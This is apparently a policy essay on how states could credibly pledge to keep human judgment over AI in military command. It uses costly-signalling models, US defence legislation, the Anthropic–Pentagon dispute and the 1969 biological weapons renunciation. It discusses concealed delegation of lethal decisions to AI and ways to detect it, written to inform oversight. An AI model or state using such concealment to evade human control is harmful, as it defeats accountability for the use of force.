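|---|---|---|
| Paid now | Sunk costs | Reducible costs, which the state can later recover by keeping its word |
| Paid later | Installment costs | Tied hands |

If the United States builds a nuclear base on an ally's territory, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. Quek's examples of reducible costs include President Kennedy's evacuation of military families from the US base at Guantanamo during the Cuban Missile Crisis. The evacuation was immediately disruptive, but it would have reduced American losses if Kennedy had carried out his threat and gone to war.

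To support a pledge of restraint, a reducible cost has to be one that the state recovers by keeping its promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) suggests escrow, in which a state hands assets to a third party and forfeits them if it breaks its word. The paper discusses a much larger promise, that the United States would not use very powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, but a state could also use escrow to back a pledge to keep human judgment in military command.

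Real measures usually combine several kinds of cost. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, modelled troop mobilisation, which costs money immediately and also ties the state's hands by improving its chances in a war. States sometimes bluff in that model, but not in models with only one kind of cost.

### How large the cost has to be

Let *V* be what A gains if B believes its pledge, *L* what A loses if its secret delegation is exposed, *p* the probability of exposure, and *s* a cost A bears now. These letters had other meanings in the formula for conditional pledges. If A bears no cost and risks no loss, B assumes A is delegating, and A gains nothing.

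A delegating state that imitates a restrained one can expect to end up with *V* − *s* − *pL*. It has no reason to imitate if

*s* + *pL* ≥ *V*.

A restrained state has no secret delegation to expose, so it ends up with *V* − *s*. It is still willing to signal if

*s* ≤ *V*.

In *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, Sterbenz and Trager describe the equivalent rule for threats. The cost must be high enough that a bluffer would rather not make the threat, even if its rival would believe it.

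Suppose *V* is 10 and *L* is 40. If A relies on tying hands alone, *s* is 0 and *p* must be at least 0.25. If *p* is only 0.05, the expected penalty for cheating is 2, so A must also pay between 8 and 10 up front.

| Probability of exposure (*p*) | Expected penalty (*pL*) | Lowest *s* that deters imitation | What a restrained state has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
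| 0.10 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If nobody could catch A cheating, its commitment would be credible only if it spent as much as it hoped to gain by cheating. Every increase in *p*, the probability of detection, reduces the amount it must spend, so a restrained state should want any cheating to be easy to detect.

The penalty *L* is hard to estimate. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* cites research suggesting that national security experts are less forgiving of an error by an AI-directed system than of a human error, partly because they want to punish the rival for delegating. That would make *L* large if an accident exposed the delegation. But *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) cites experiments in which the public punished leaders less for breaking assurances than for breaking threats, or not at all.

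B has some control over *V*. As Yoder notes, a dishonest state gains less by pretending if its rival keeps up limited opposition whatever it hears. If B relaxed so little that *V* was 2, a 0.05 probability of exposure would be enough without any payment up front. B can then believe a pledge made without that payment, as long as B doesn't stake much on it.

These results assume that B roughly knows the values and can see A pay *s*, that both kinds of state gain the same *V* from being believed, that a delegating state delegates whatever the penalty, and that nobody wrongly exposes an honest state.

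The last assumption is the least realistic. If a restrained state has a probability *q* of being falsely accused and suffering the full penalty, it will pay at most *V* − *qL*. With *q* at 0.02, A would pay up to 9.2, which is still above 8. With *q* at 0.05, the same as *p*, only a payment of exactly 8 works, and A gains nothing by making it. If false exposure is more likely than true exposure, no payment works.

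B's task is easier if we no longer assume that a delegating state always delegates. In Patell and Guest's formal model, if the penalty for breaking a promise exceeds the gain, an aggressive state makes the same promise as a restrained one and keeps it. B never learns which kind of state it faces, but it doesn't need to know as long as the penalty lasts.

Escrow could raise the penalty that far. At a *p* of 0.05, *L* would have to be 200 for tying hands alone to work, so A would have to deposit 160 on top of the 40 it already stands to lose. If A is restrained, it would eventually get the deposit back. But the deposit is sixteen times what A hopes to gain from the pledge, and both A and B would have to trust whoever held it. Patell and Guest add that a state could wait until it had its assets back and then break its word.

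### Five measures and who could fake them

CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023) sorts AI policies under the four mechanisms. It puts public policy statements under tying hands, testing facilities under sunk costs, sustained verification under installment costs, and investment in more interpretable AI models under reducible costs. This shows how A would incur the cost of a measure, but B also needs to know what the same measure would cost a state that was cheating.

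| Measure | What A pays | How a delegating state could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Buy equipment that needs crews | Money now, and lives at risk later | Buy it and let software choose the targets |
| Accept slower procedures | Lost speed | Let software decide at once, then wait |
| Fund more approving officers | Salaries every year | Hire them and have them click |
| Publish detailed rules | A penalty if caught, and some military secrecy | Publish them and ignore them |
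| Invite observers | More secrecy | Show them a model headquarters |

**Crewed equipment.** Suppose A buys crewed bombers instead of cheaper drones. B can see the cockpits, and A will probably be slower to start a fight in which its own pilots could die. Sterbenz and Trager argue that autonomous weapons greatly reduce the loss of life, expense and political damage that come with using force, and crews would bring some of that back. But A's pledge is about who approves a strike, and crewed bombers don't show that a person does, because a pilot can fly to coordinates that software chose.

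B should also count only what A spent because of the pledge. Patell and Guest make this point about research on getting AI models to follow their specifications, which a government would want to fund anyway. A may have bought the bombers to please its air force or keep a factory open. Equipment that got in the way of delegation would be better evidence. For example, a launcher might have no link to the planning software, so that a crew member had to type in every target. Even then, a delegating state could hand the crew a printed list of the software's targets.

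**Slower procedures.** A could promise not to bomb any fixed target within six hours of identifying it. If A is restrained, its officers need most of that time anyway, so the rule might cost it 1. If A is delegating, its software could have made the decision in seconds, and waiting might cost it 8. At a *p* of 0.05, the delegating state would gain nothing by making the same promise, since 8 plus the expected penalty of 2 equals *V*. The restrained state would keep 9, compared with 2 if it had to spend 8 in cash. This kind of signal is the most attractive to an honest state because the cost falls mainly on dishonest ones.

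There are two difficulties. B can't see when A identifies a target, although it might notice if A regularly bombed new buildings within an hour of a drone passing over them. And waiting does little harm to A if it delegates to save staff and has no use for the speed.

**Approving officers.** Before a war, A could hire the 60 extra officers it would need to approve 2,400 strikes a day. A delegating state would pay the same salaries and could give the officers other work, so the expense alone is weak evidence that A is not delegating. The officers may be more useful as witnesses. If each officer independently had a 1% chance of revealing in a given year that approval was nominal, 29 of them would bring *p* to 0.25.

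**Published rules** are easy for anyone to copy, and the penalty *L* may never apply unless they are precise. Precision requires A to give up some secrecy, as it did in the redrafted pledge. Publication might also lead rivals to speed up their own programmes. Patell and Guest warn that rivals might do this if they took a revision of Directive 3000.09 as a hint that the US government knew of new AI capabilities.

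If observers raised *p* from 0.05 to 0.25, A wouldn't have to pay anything else up front. But each added measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information, as War on the Rocks notes.

Governments may refuse the measures that would persuade a rival most. Reiter argues that states avoid tying their hands when they commit to go to war and prefer to sink costs, because they want to be able to stay out of the wrong war. By Reiter's account, all alliances made since 1945 contain language flexible enough to let a member stay out. A pledge about command is a different sort of commitment, but A's generals would similarly fear being stuck with slow approvals in a war they were losing. B should look for the exception the generals insisted on and lower its estimate of *pL* accordingly.

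### How people read costly signals

The formula assumes that B notices what A pays and draws the right conclusion. Quek (2016) tested this in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* with two games played for real rewards, one online and one in a laboratory with a sample from MIT. Players randomly given high resolve were more likely to pay for a costly signal, as theory predicts. But recipients were equally likely to back down whether or not the sender had paid. Threats that cost nothing deterred 51% of recipients online and 56% in the laboratory.

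In his later paper, Quek asked 1,707 American adults about a country that threatens war over territory. Each person read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 was "extremely costly". They then rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Kind of cost | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
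| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost made a threat no more convincing than no cost, except when the country could recover it by carrying out the threat. A large cost made the threat more convincing in every case, though for installment costs the improvement over a free threat was not statistically significant. Scores are not comparable across rows, because the wording of the questions evidently affected them. The threats in the first column all cost nothing, yet their average scores differ by more than a point.

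Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) put similar questions to members of Israel's parliament and to the public, and found that both sinking costs and tying hands made threats more credible. According to Quek, the politicians responded much as the public did, so leaders may not read signals very differently from the public.

All of these experiments concerned threats. Yoder argues that reassurance is harder, partly because most reassuring signals harm even honest states. A state that disarms to prove its good intentions also becomes weaker against every other state. The experiments still suggest A should avoid half measures. If it hires five more officers and announces this as proof of restraint, B may be no more convinced than if A had done nothing.

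### Better AI raises the price of restraint

As military AI improves, a state gives up more by keeping people in charge, which should make visible restraint more convincing. Suppose *p* is 0.05 and a delegating state would lose only 5 from the delay under A's six-hour rule. Adding the expected penalty of 2 gives 7, which is less than *V*, so a delegating state would still imitate A. If better software raised the loss from the delay to 9, the total would be 11, which is more than *V*, and the same rule would separate the two kinds of state.

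But better software also makes deception more profitable, because a rival that has relaxed is more exposed to a fast attack. If a delegating state's gain rises from 10 to 14 while a restrained state still gains 10, the total cost of 11 is no longer enough to deter deception. A could close the gap by adding a cash payment of 3 to the rule. If the rule still cost a restrained state only 1, that state would keep 6 after the payment. Cash alone would not work, because a delegating state would now pay more to be believed than a restrained state would.

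Patell and Guest reach a similar conclusion about sunk costs in their more extreme case. An aggressive state that expects to become dominant gains more from avoiding a preventive war than a restrained one does, so it will match any sunk cost the restrained state accepts. Yoder finds the same difficulty with rising powers in general, which have good reason to behave well until they are strong. Slow procedures can avoid this problem because they burden a delegating state more than a restrained one, but they will also fail if the gain from deception grows much faster than the burden of waiting.

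A's intentions may also change. A state that is sincerely restrained today may lose interest in restraint once the advantage of dropping it becomes large enough, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. If delegating openly became worth 4 to A, it would pay no more than 6 to have B believe its pledge. At a *p* of 0.05, deterring imitation takes at least 8, so A would stop signalling if cash were its only signal.

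The outcome probably depends on the type of decision. An ammunition depot will still be there tomorrow, so a cheat would gain little by using faster software to strike it sooner. The temptation to cheat is much greater in the first hours of a war, when A might destroy B's aircraft before they leave the ground. In such cases, a six-hour wait could seriously harm a restrained state too, and cash alone may not be enough, so A would have to raise the probability of exposure. If the delegating state gains 14, a *p* of 0.20 would again leave a range of payments, from 6 to 10, that only a restrained state would make.

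## Using legislatures, courts and suppliers to hold a government to its pledge

A could make exposure more likely without admitting foreign inspectors if people inside A could discover secret delegation and punish the government for it. In a democracy, the elected legislature, independent courts and private suppliers might do this. Political scientists have long argued over whether such institutions make a government's word more believable, although nearly all of that work concerns threats of war.

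### How voters could make a threat believable

In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), James Fearon modelled a crisis between two governments that can each attack, back down or let the crisis escalate. Escalating in public raises audience costs, the penalty a leader's public or political allies impose for breaking a public commitment. Once this penalty is high enough, the leader loses more by backing down than by fighting, and the rival can work this out. Fearon concluded that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more clearly than autocracies.

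Kenneth Schultz's *Democracy and Coercive Diplomacy* (2001) gives opposition parties a larger role. An opposition party wants the government's job and often knows more about its plans than a foreign rival does. If the party thinks a threat is a bluff, it can win votes by attacking it. If it backs the threat instead, the rival learns that a well-informed competitor doesn't think the government is bluffing.

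In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz tested whether voters punish leaders for empty threats. More than 1,100 American adults read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version the US president stayed out, and in another the president threatened to push the invaders back but then stayed out. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. The penalty was larger if the president had escalated further before backing down.

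Autocrats can also face punishment at home for backing down. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964 partly because of his retreat over Cuba. In *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008), Jessica Weeks argued that party or military elites can punish a leader if they can coordinate, and that this threat makes the leader more credible if foreigners can see it. In data on disputes between states, Weeks found that democracies had no significant signalling advantage over most autocracies, though autocrats who had concentrated power in their own hands did worse.

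Other researchers doubt that democracies' threats are more credible. In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard searched crises since 1945 for audience costs and found hardly any. Leaders mostly avoided threats that left them no way out, and voters cared more about whether a policy was good than whether it matched what leaders had said. In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser re-examined the datasets that had seemed to favour democracies and found that many of the recorded disputes contained no threat. In a dataset of about 200 explicit threats made between 1918 and 2001, democracies' threats succeeded no more often than those of other states.

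The historical record can't show how much voters punish leaders who break their word, because leaders who fear audience costs avoid empty threats and so are never punished. Experiments can't settle it either, since nobody in Tomz's survey had to weigh the broken promise against taxes or jobs in an election. Voters probably do punish leaders to some extent, but B would be unwise to rely heavily on it.

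### Restraint that voters can't see

If a president threatens to repel an invasion and then doesn't, everyone can see that the troops never left. But if A's government secretly lets software approve strikes, voters find out only if somebody tells them. Suppose an exposed breach also lowered the leader's approval by 16 points. With a 5% chance of exposure, the expected loss would be 0.8 points.

Voters may not mind much even then. The public seems to punish broken assurances less than broken threats, and a government that delegated during a war could claim that it had saved soldiers' lives.

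The US bombing of Cambodia is a useful precedent because it involved false strike records. From March 1969 to May 1970, American B-52s secretly bombed targets in Cambodia while the air force's records placed the strikes in South Vietnam. The New York Times reported on the raids within two months, but the government kept up the deception, and the Pentagon left the raids out of even the classified figures it gave the Senate Armed Services Committee. In 1973, after Richard Nixon had won re-election, a former air force major named Hal Knight told the committee that he had falsified some of the records. A year later the House Judiciary Committee voted 26 to 12 against impeaching Nixon over the bombing.

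The false records held up for about four years, and the eventual penalty was small. But Knight could testify before a hostile committee and go home afterwards, and a newspaper could print the leak. Voters in a democracy may punish a breach no more harshly than an autocrat's colleagues would. If democracies are more believable about secret restraint, it is probably because more people can expose a breach and survive doing so.

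### What US law makes the Pentagon report

Congress has included several checks on military AI in its yearly defence authorization acts, which set policy for the Pentagon. The Congressional Research Service summarises the three that require reports. The 2025 act also states as policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decisions on nuclear use.

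| Provision | What Congress gets | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 act, section 251 | Notice within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, with reasons | A power to stop the change |
| 2025 act, section 1066 | A yearly report on approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons, through 2029 | Software that only recommends |
| 2026 act, section 1061 | Notice of any waiver issued under the directive | Weapons that never needed the senior reviews |
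| 2025 act, nuclear policy statement | No report | A penalty, or a duty to prove compliance |

These laws make it harder for the Pentagon to change its rules without Congress noticing. If the Pentagon met the September deadline for the revision the White House ordered, the defence committees should have received a description and explanation of the changes by early October, though neither is public.

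None of the reports would reveal that a general had signed a plan without reading it, because doing so involves no change to a directive, no deployment of a new autonomous weapon and no waiver.

Congress can punish an agency that ignores a reporting duty. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, notes that the Senate's draft of the next defence act would restrict officials' travel until they meet set objectives. Congress could impose a similar penalty for late notices about autonomous weapons, which would be minor but would affect officials personally.

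### The 2027 defence bill

Both chambers of Congress have considered going further in the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on June 10, 2026. The draft would require the exercise of human judgment and the keeping of records on how software selected targets. It would also turn the directive's senior review process into law, create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and ban the use of AI and autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

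According to the Arms Control Association, most of the text came from a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. By Schultz's logic, a rival can learn from this agreement, because a rule backed by both parties is more likely to survive an election than one party's rule. But the same draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, so both parties also want more military AI.

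The draft borrows from another bill by Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Kelly's aim as keeping authority over lethal force in human hands. The draft would require the military to design and use systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility". Like NATO's clause on responsibility, this wording specifies who is to blame but not how much judgment that person must exercise.

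The nuclear ban is much easier to test. It would turn part of what administrations have promised in policy documents into a prohibition that a later president could not simply rescind. But it covers only the decision to launch, not the warnings that inform that decision. It also omits a ban on AI for nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

The House Armed Services Committee's text covers planning software, which the directive leaves out. According to *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the text would require new or revised guidelines for systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force". It lists operational planning, target development, the choice of weapons and recommendations to engage. Bryan Clark of the Hudson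 Institute called this a "big change" and noted that the military had used such systems to plan strikes in the war with Iran.

The House text would apply some rules to the general's planning software, and perhaps also to software that proposed moving two armoured divisions to a border. But the Pentagon would write the guidelines and could again use the word "appropriate". William Bender, a retired air force general, supports oversight but told the magazine that it would be difficult to loosen restrictions quickly enough as the software improves.

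Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) records that by mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's version was still the committee's draft. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include robust limits. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026, and negotiators can drop or weaken a provision until the final vote.

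Even a good law needs someone to check compliance. The Senate committee would give much of the testing to the Pentagon's office of operational test and evaluation, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

### Secrecy and the next government

Legislators who receive a secret report can question officials and cut budgets, but they usually can't tell the public what they read. This weakens Schultz's mechanism. An opposition party can't gain votes from a breach it isn't allowed to mention, and the rival can't tell whether the party is silent because of secrecy rules or because it is satisfied. Classified annexes have the same effect, since a rival that sees three approved weapons in a public report doesn't know how many more the annex lists.

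State A could give its opposition information that it is allowed to make public. A could turn the redrafted pledge into law and require a monthly report to a small parliamentary committee, listing the number of planned strikes and the number of shifts that approving officers worked. In a 30-day month, a restrained A would report 7,200 strikes and 600 shifts, or 12 targets per shift. A delegating A with one officer on each shift would report 7,200 strikes and 60 shifts, or 120 targets per shift, which is four times the limit. The committee could detect the breach from these totals without learning the names of any targets.

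The committee's chair and its senior opposition member would then both sign and publish one sentence stating that A had kept the limit. B would learn no targets or staffing numbers, but it would know that an opposition politician who had seen the figures, and who might win votes by exposing a breach, had signed the statement. B would also know if that politician refused to sign.

This is cheap and I would expect few generals to object on grounds of secrecy, but it has several weaknesses.

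The officers could be clicking without reading, and the totals would not show it. The opposition could withhold its signature out of spite, or sign in wartime for fear of looking unpatriotic. The committee would also depend on figures from the defence ministry, as the Senate did over Cambodia, so it would need its own auditors with access to the logs.

A law is also harder to undo than a policy. President Trump revoked Biden's memorandum on AI in national security with a signature, but repealing a statute takes votes in both chambers, which a rival can watch. That would give B some of the warning it lacks when a government changes an internal rule. The protection is far from complete, because Section 1066 expires in 2029 unless Congress renews it, and presidents of both parties have signed defence acts while declaring that some provisions could not bind them as commander in chief.

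### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A supplier could also hold a government to its pledge by refusing to let it use a product to delegate command decisions. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the US company that makes the AI model Claude, had a dispute over a very similar refusal. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history.

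US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company's terms for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses", and the company agreed to drop most of its restrictions except those two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth gave it three days to lift those too.

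Anthropic refused, and on February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company. The Pentagon then designated it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems.

The Pentagon argued that the law and elected leaders, not a company, should set the limits on military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a war, and said its leaders had offered exceptions to their limits only if the Pentagon called for permission in real time. Outside government, Thayer (2026) similarly argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology.

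Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company accepted that the government makes military decisions and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It said the government was punishing it for its public views on AI safety. It sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two statutes.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
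|---|---|---|
| March 26 | District court, San Francisco | Blocked the first designation for the time being |
| April 8 | Appeals court, Washington | Refused to suspend the second designation |
| August 27 | District court, San Francisco | Struck down the first designation |
| September 25 | Appeals court, Washington | Upheld the second designation, 2–1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. By then, the government had backed away from its claim that the company could access a deployed model, and relied instead on the risk that a future version might be corrupted. A week later, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist, although the administration did not fully agree on it, according to *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026).

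The Washington court found the second designation reasonable. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports its argument that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The court had not decided by November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

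### What a supplier can and can't check

Anthropic could not have caught the Pentagon breaking its terms. The limits existed only in a contract. The company could not see the military's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Its software for national security customers recorded risk scores for prompts, but the company had no access to the scores.

The contract also covered only part of what a pledge of human judgment would, because it prohibited lethal autonomous warfare but not human approval given without real review. A supplier could train a model to refuse to fire a weapon by itself, but a model that drafts target lists cannot reliably detect whether anyone reads them.

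Giving the supplier access to the logs would solve the first problem, but it would alarm generals because a private company would then hold a record of every strike. The government could also still buy elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. If A can choose among five comparable suppliers, and each has an independent 50% chance of insisting on a limit, the chance that all five insist is about 3%.

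Even Anthropic's victory in San Francisco left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Both courts were also judging the government's treatment of a company, not whether officers decide on strikes. A court would probably dismiss a lawsuit about that before examining the evidence. After US missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan in 1998, its owners sued, and in 2010 the same Washington appeals court rejected the case, ruling that it raised a political question that courts should not answer.

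Courts tend to defer to the government most during a war, when a pledge of human judgment is hardest to keep. In its April order, the Washington court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in "an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

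A rival should not read the dispute as proof that the United States was delegating lethal decisions, because a government could refuse to let a company set the limit and still keep the limit itself. But the Pentagon's insistence on "all lawful uses" makes the content of US law more important. If Congress enacted the Senate committee's nuclear ban, "all lawful uses" would no longer include an AI decision to launch, whichever company supplied the model. A could go further and require by law that every military AI contract contain its pledge, so that it couldn't get round one supplier's refusal by hiring another.

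### The rule on ending contracts

US policy has moved the other way. NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, directs agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the targets as AI companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the memorandum also bars companies from disabling models the government has deployed.

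The ban on disabling models has a sound military reason. Commanders do not want software that a company can switch off during a battle, and a rival might try to bribe or hack whoever held the switch. The rule on ending contracts is harder to defend as a safety measure, because it penalises a company for stating limits in advance, when the Pentagon still has time to choose another supplier.

It also makes suppliers less useful to a rival as witnesses. Before 2026, B might have been somewhat reassured if none of a government's AI suppliers complained about how it used their products. Once a company risks losing its contracts by objecting, its silence is much weaker evidence that the government is keeping its pledge. Other suppliers will be aware of Anthropic's estimate that the designation and the wider ban, if they took effect, would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

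### Audiences in China and Russia

China has no opposition party, its courts answer to the Communist Party, and its law obliges companies to assist state intelligence work. A Chinese supplier that publicly refused a military contract for the reasons Anthropic gave would take a far greater risk than Anthropic did. Under Weeks's argument, the party elite could still hold a leader to a pledge, but Xi Jinping has weakened that elite. He abolished the presidential term limit in 2018 and has since purged senior generals, including, in October 2025, He Weidong, a vice chairman of the body that commands the armed forces.

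The party has its own motive for keeping people in charge. It has always insisted on controlling the army and places political commissars beside commanders. Software that moved divisions without a party official's approval would threaten that control. But the desire for control could also favour delegation, since a leader who distrusts his generals may prefer a program that can't plot against him. A foreign analyst would do better to look for signs that commissars still take part in planning than to wait for public criticism.

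Domestic pressure is even less likely to hold Russia to a pledge. Weeks found that personal rule like Vladimir Putin's is the least able to generate audience costs, and since March 2022 Russians have risked prison for "discrediting" the armed forces. Pro-war military bloggers do criticise commanders, sometimes harshly, but they mostly complain about defeats and shortages, so they would probably support greater use of software in command if it won battles.

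## Testing the plan against the 1969 renunciation of biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States was giving up biological weapons. The promise had many features that should help convince a rival. It was unconditional and fairly precise, the government destroyed its stocks while reporters watched, and Congress and the press could look for a breach. Defectors and archives have since revealed much of the Soviet response. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme until it was by far the largest and most sophisticated ever.

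### How the United States gave up the weapons

Time's *Defense* reported after the announcement that the Pentagon had argued it needed chemical and biological weapons to match those of the Soviet Union. But the defense secretary himself, Melvin Laird, had requested a review. His memorandum is the first document in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a collection of official records.

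The review took six months. Its main product, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policies on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), urged readers to keep the distinction between chemical and biological weapons clearly in mind. Nixon did so, renouncing biological weapons altogether but keeping lethal chemical ones for retaliation.

Jonathan Tucker's *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), a history of the decision, explains that biological weapons appealed little to US planners because their effects depended on the weather and took days to appear, and because the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep some capability but lost the argument. Nixon told the speechwriter William Safire that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

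Secret US field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a huge scale, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*. The United States already had more powerful nuclear weapons, so it was better off if no country had biological ones. The article suggests that Nixon wanted poorer countries to think biological weapons were useless, so that they wouldn't acquire a cheap counter to American nuclear weapons.

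The announcement left out toxins, poisons that living things produce. Toxins can't reproduce, so the army could argue that they were chemicals and keep them. Nixon closed this gap in February 1970 by renouncing toxins too, however they were made. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *Annual Review of United States Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970) was ready by that November, so somebody inside the government was at least checking what the laboratories did.

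The army destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972, and the government began converting laboratories to cancer research. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed the only known breach, by a CIA scientist who had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite Nixon's order. The agency's former director testified that he had told his staff to destroy it. The amount was tiny by military standards, but the episode shows that a government can make a pledge sincerely without knowing that one of its officials is ignoring it.

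No evidence has emerged that the United States ever resumed an offensive biological weapons programme. Soviet intelligence had good reason to look for such evidence but apparently never found any.

### A convention without inspections

In July 1969, before Nixon's announcement, Britain proposed a treaty banning biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union opposed separating them from chemical weapons until 1971. The British draft would have banned research on the weapons and provided for on-site verification, but American and Soviet negotiators deleted both provisions. States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

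The convention allows states to hold dangerous microbes in types and amounts that protective or other peaceful purposes justify. Whether a flask of anthrax is legal therefore depends on what its owner intends to do with it. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

### Biopreparat and its civilian cover

Soviet leaders were meanwhile deciding to expand their own biological weapons programme. Zilinskas dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971 in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia* (2016), while Leitenberg dates it to the end of 1971 in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). Their long joint history of the programme, published in 2012, relied heavily on interviews with its former scientists because Russia keeps the military's records secret.

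The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s the programme was stagnating, and one of its scientists later claimed that commanders had considered closing it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, argued that genetic engineering could transform the programme. Several former weapons scientists said that he had no personal interest in weapons and wanted influence and money for Soviet biology. He is reported to have said that the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon, though the remark may be apocryphal.

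Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s that posed as a civilian drug enterprise. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites in the whole programme, plus a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants were ready to start making agents, and they could have produced thousands of tons within a year of an order. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, estimated that the programme employed about 60,000 people at its peak.

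Very few people in the Soviet program knew its full purpose. Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, had 4,200 staff, but only about 30 held the clearance for offensive work. Suppose each of those 30 had the same 1% yearly chance of revealing the secret as state A's approving officers. The chance that all 30 would have kept it for the 15 years between Vector's founding in 1974 and the first major defection would have been about 1%. Dozens of other sites kept the secret too, so the real risk per person must have been far lower. If B is a closed state, A shouldn't expect an insider to warn it soon.

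Western governments also weren't looking very hard. Davis (2014), in *The Elephant in the Room*, describes a "nuclear blindness" among officials who could hardly imagine a serious threat from anything but nuclear weapons. Davis was a British defence intelligence officer who helped question the first defector.

### The anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. US officials suspected an accident at a weapons facility. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, which can also spread anthrax, and sent doctors abroad to defend this explanation. Some American scientists found it plausible.

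The dispute lasted until Russia let outsiders investigate. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), by Matthew Meselson and colleagues, reported that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military plant. Livestock had died farther along the same line, and the wind had blown in that direction on one day shortly before people fell ill. Contaminated meat would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

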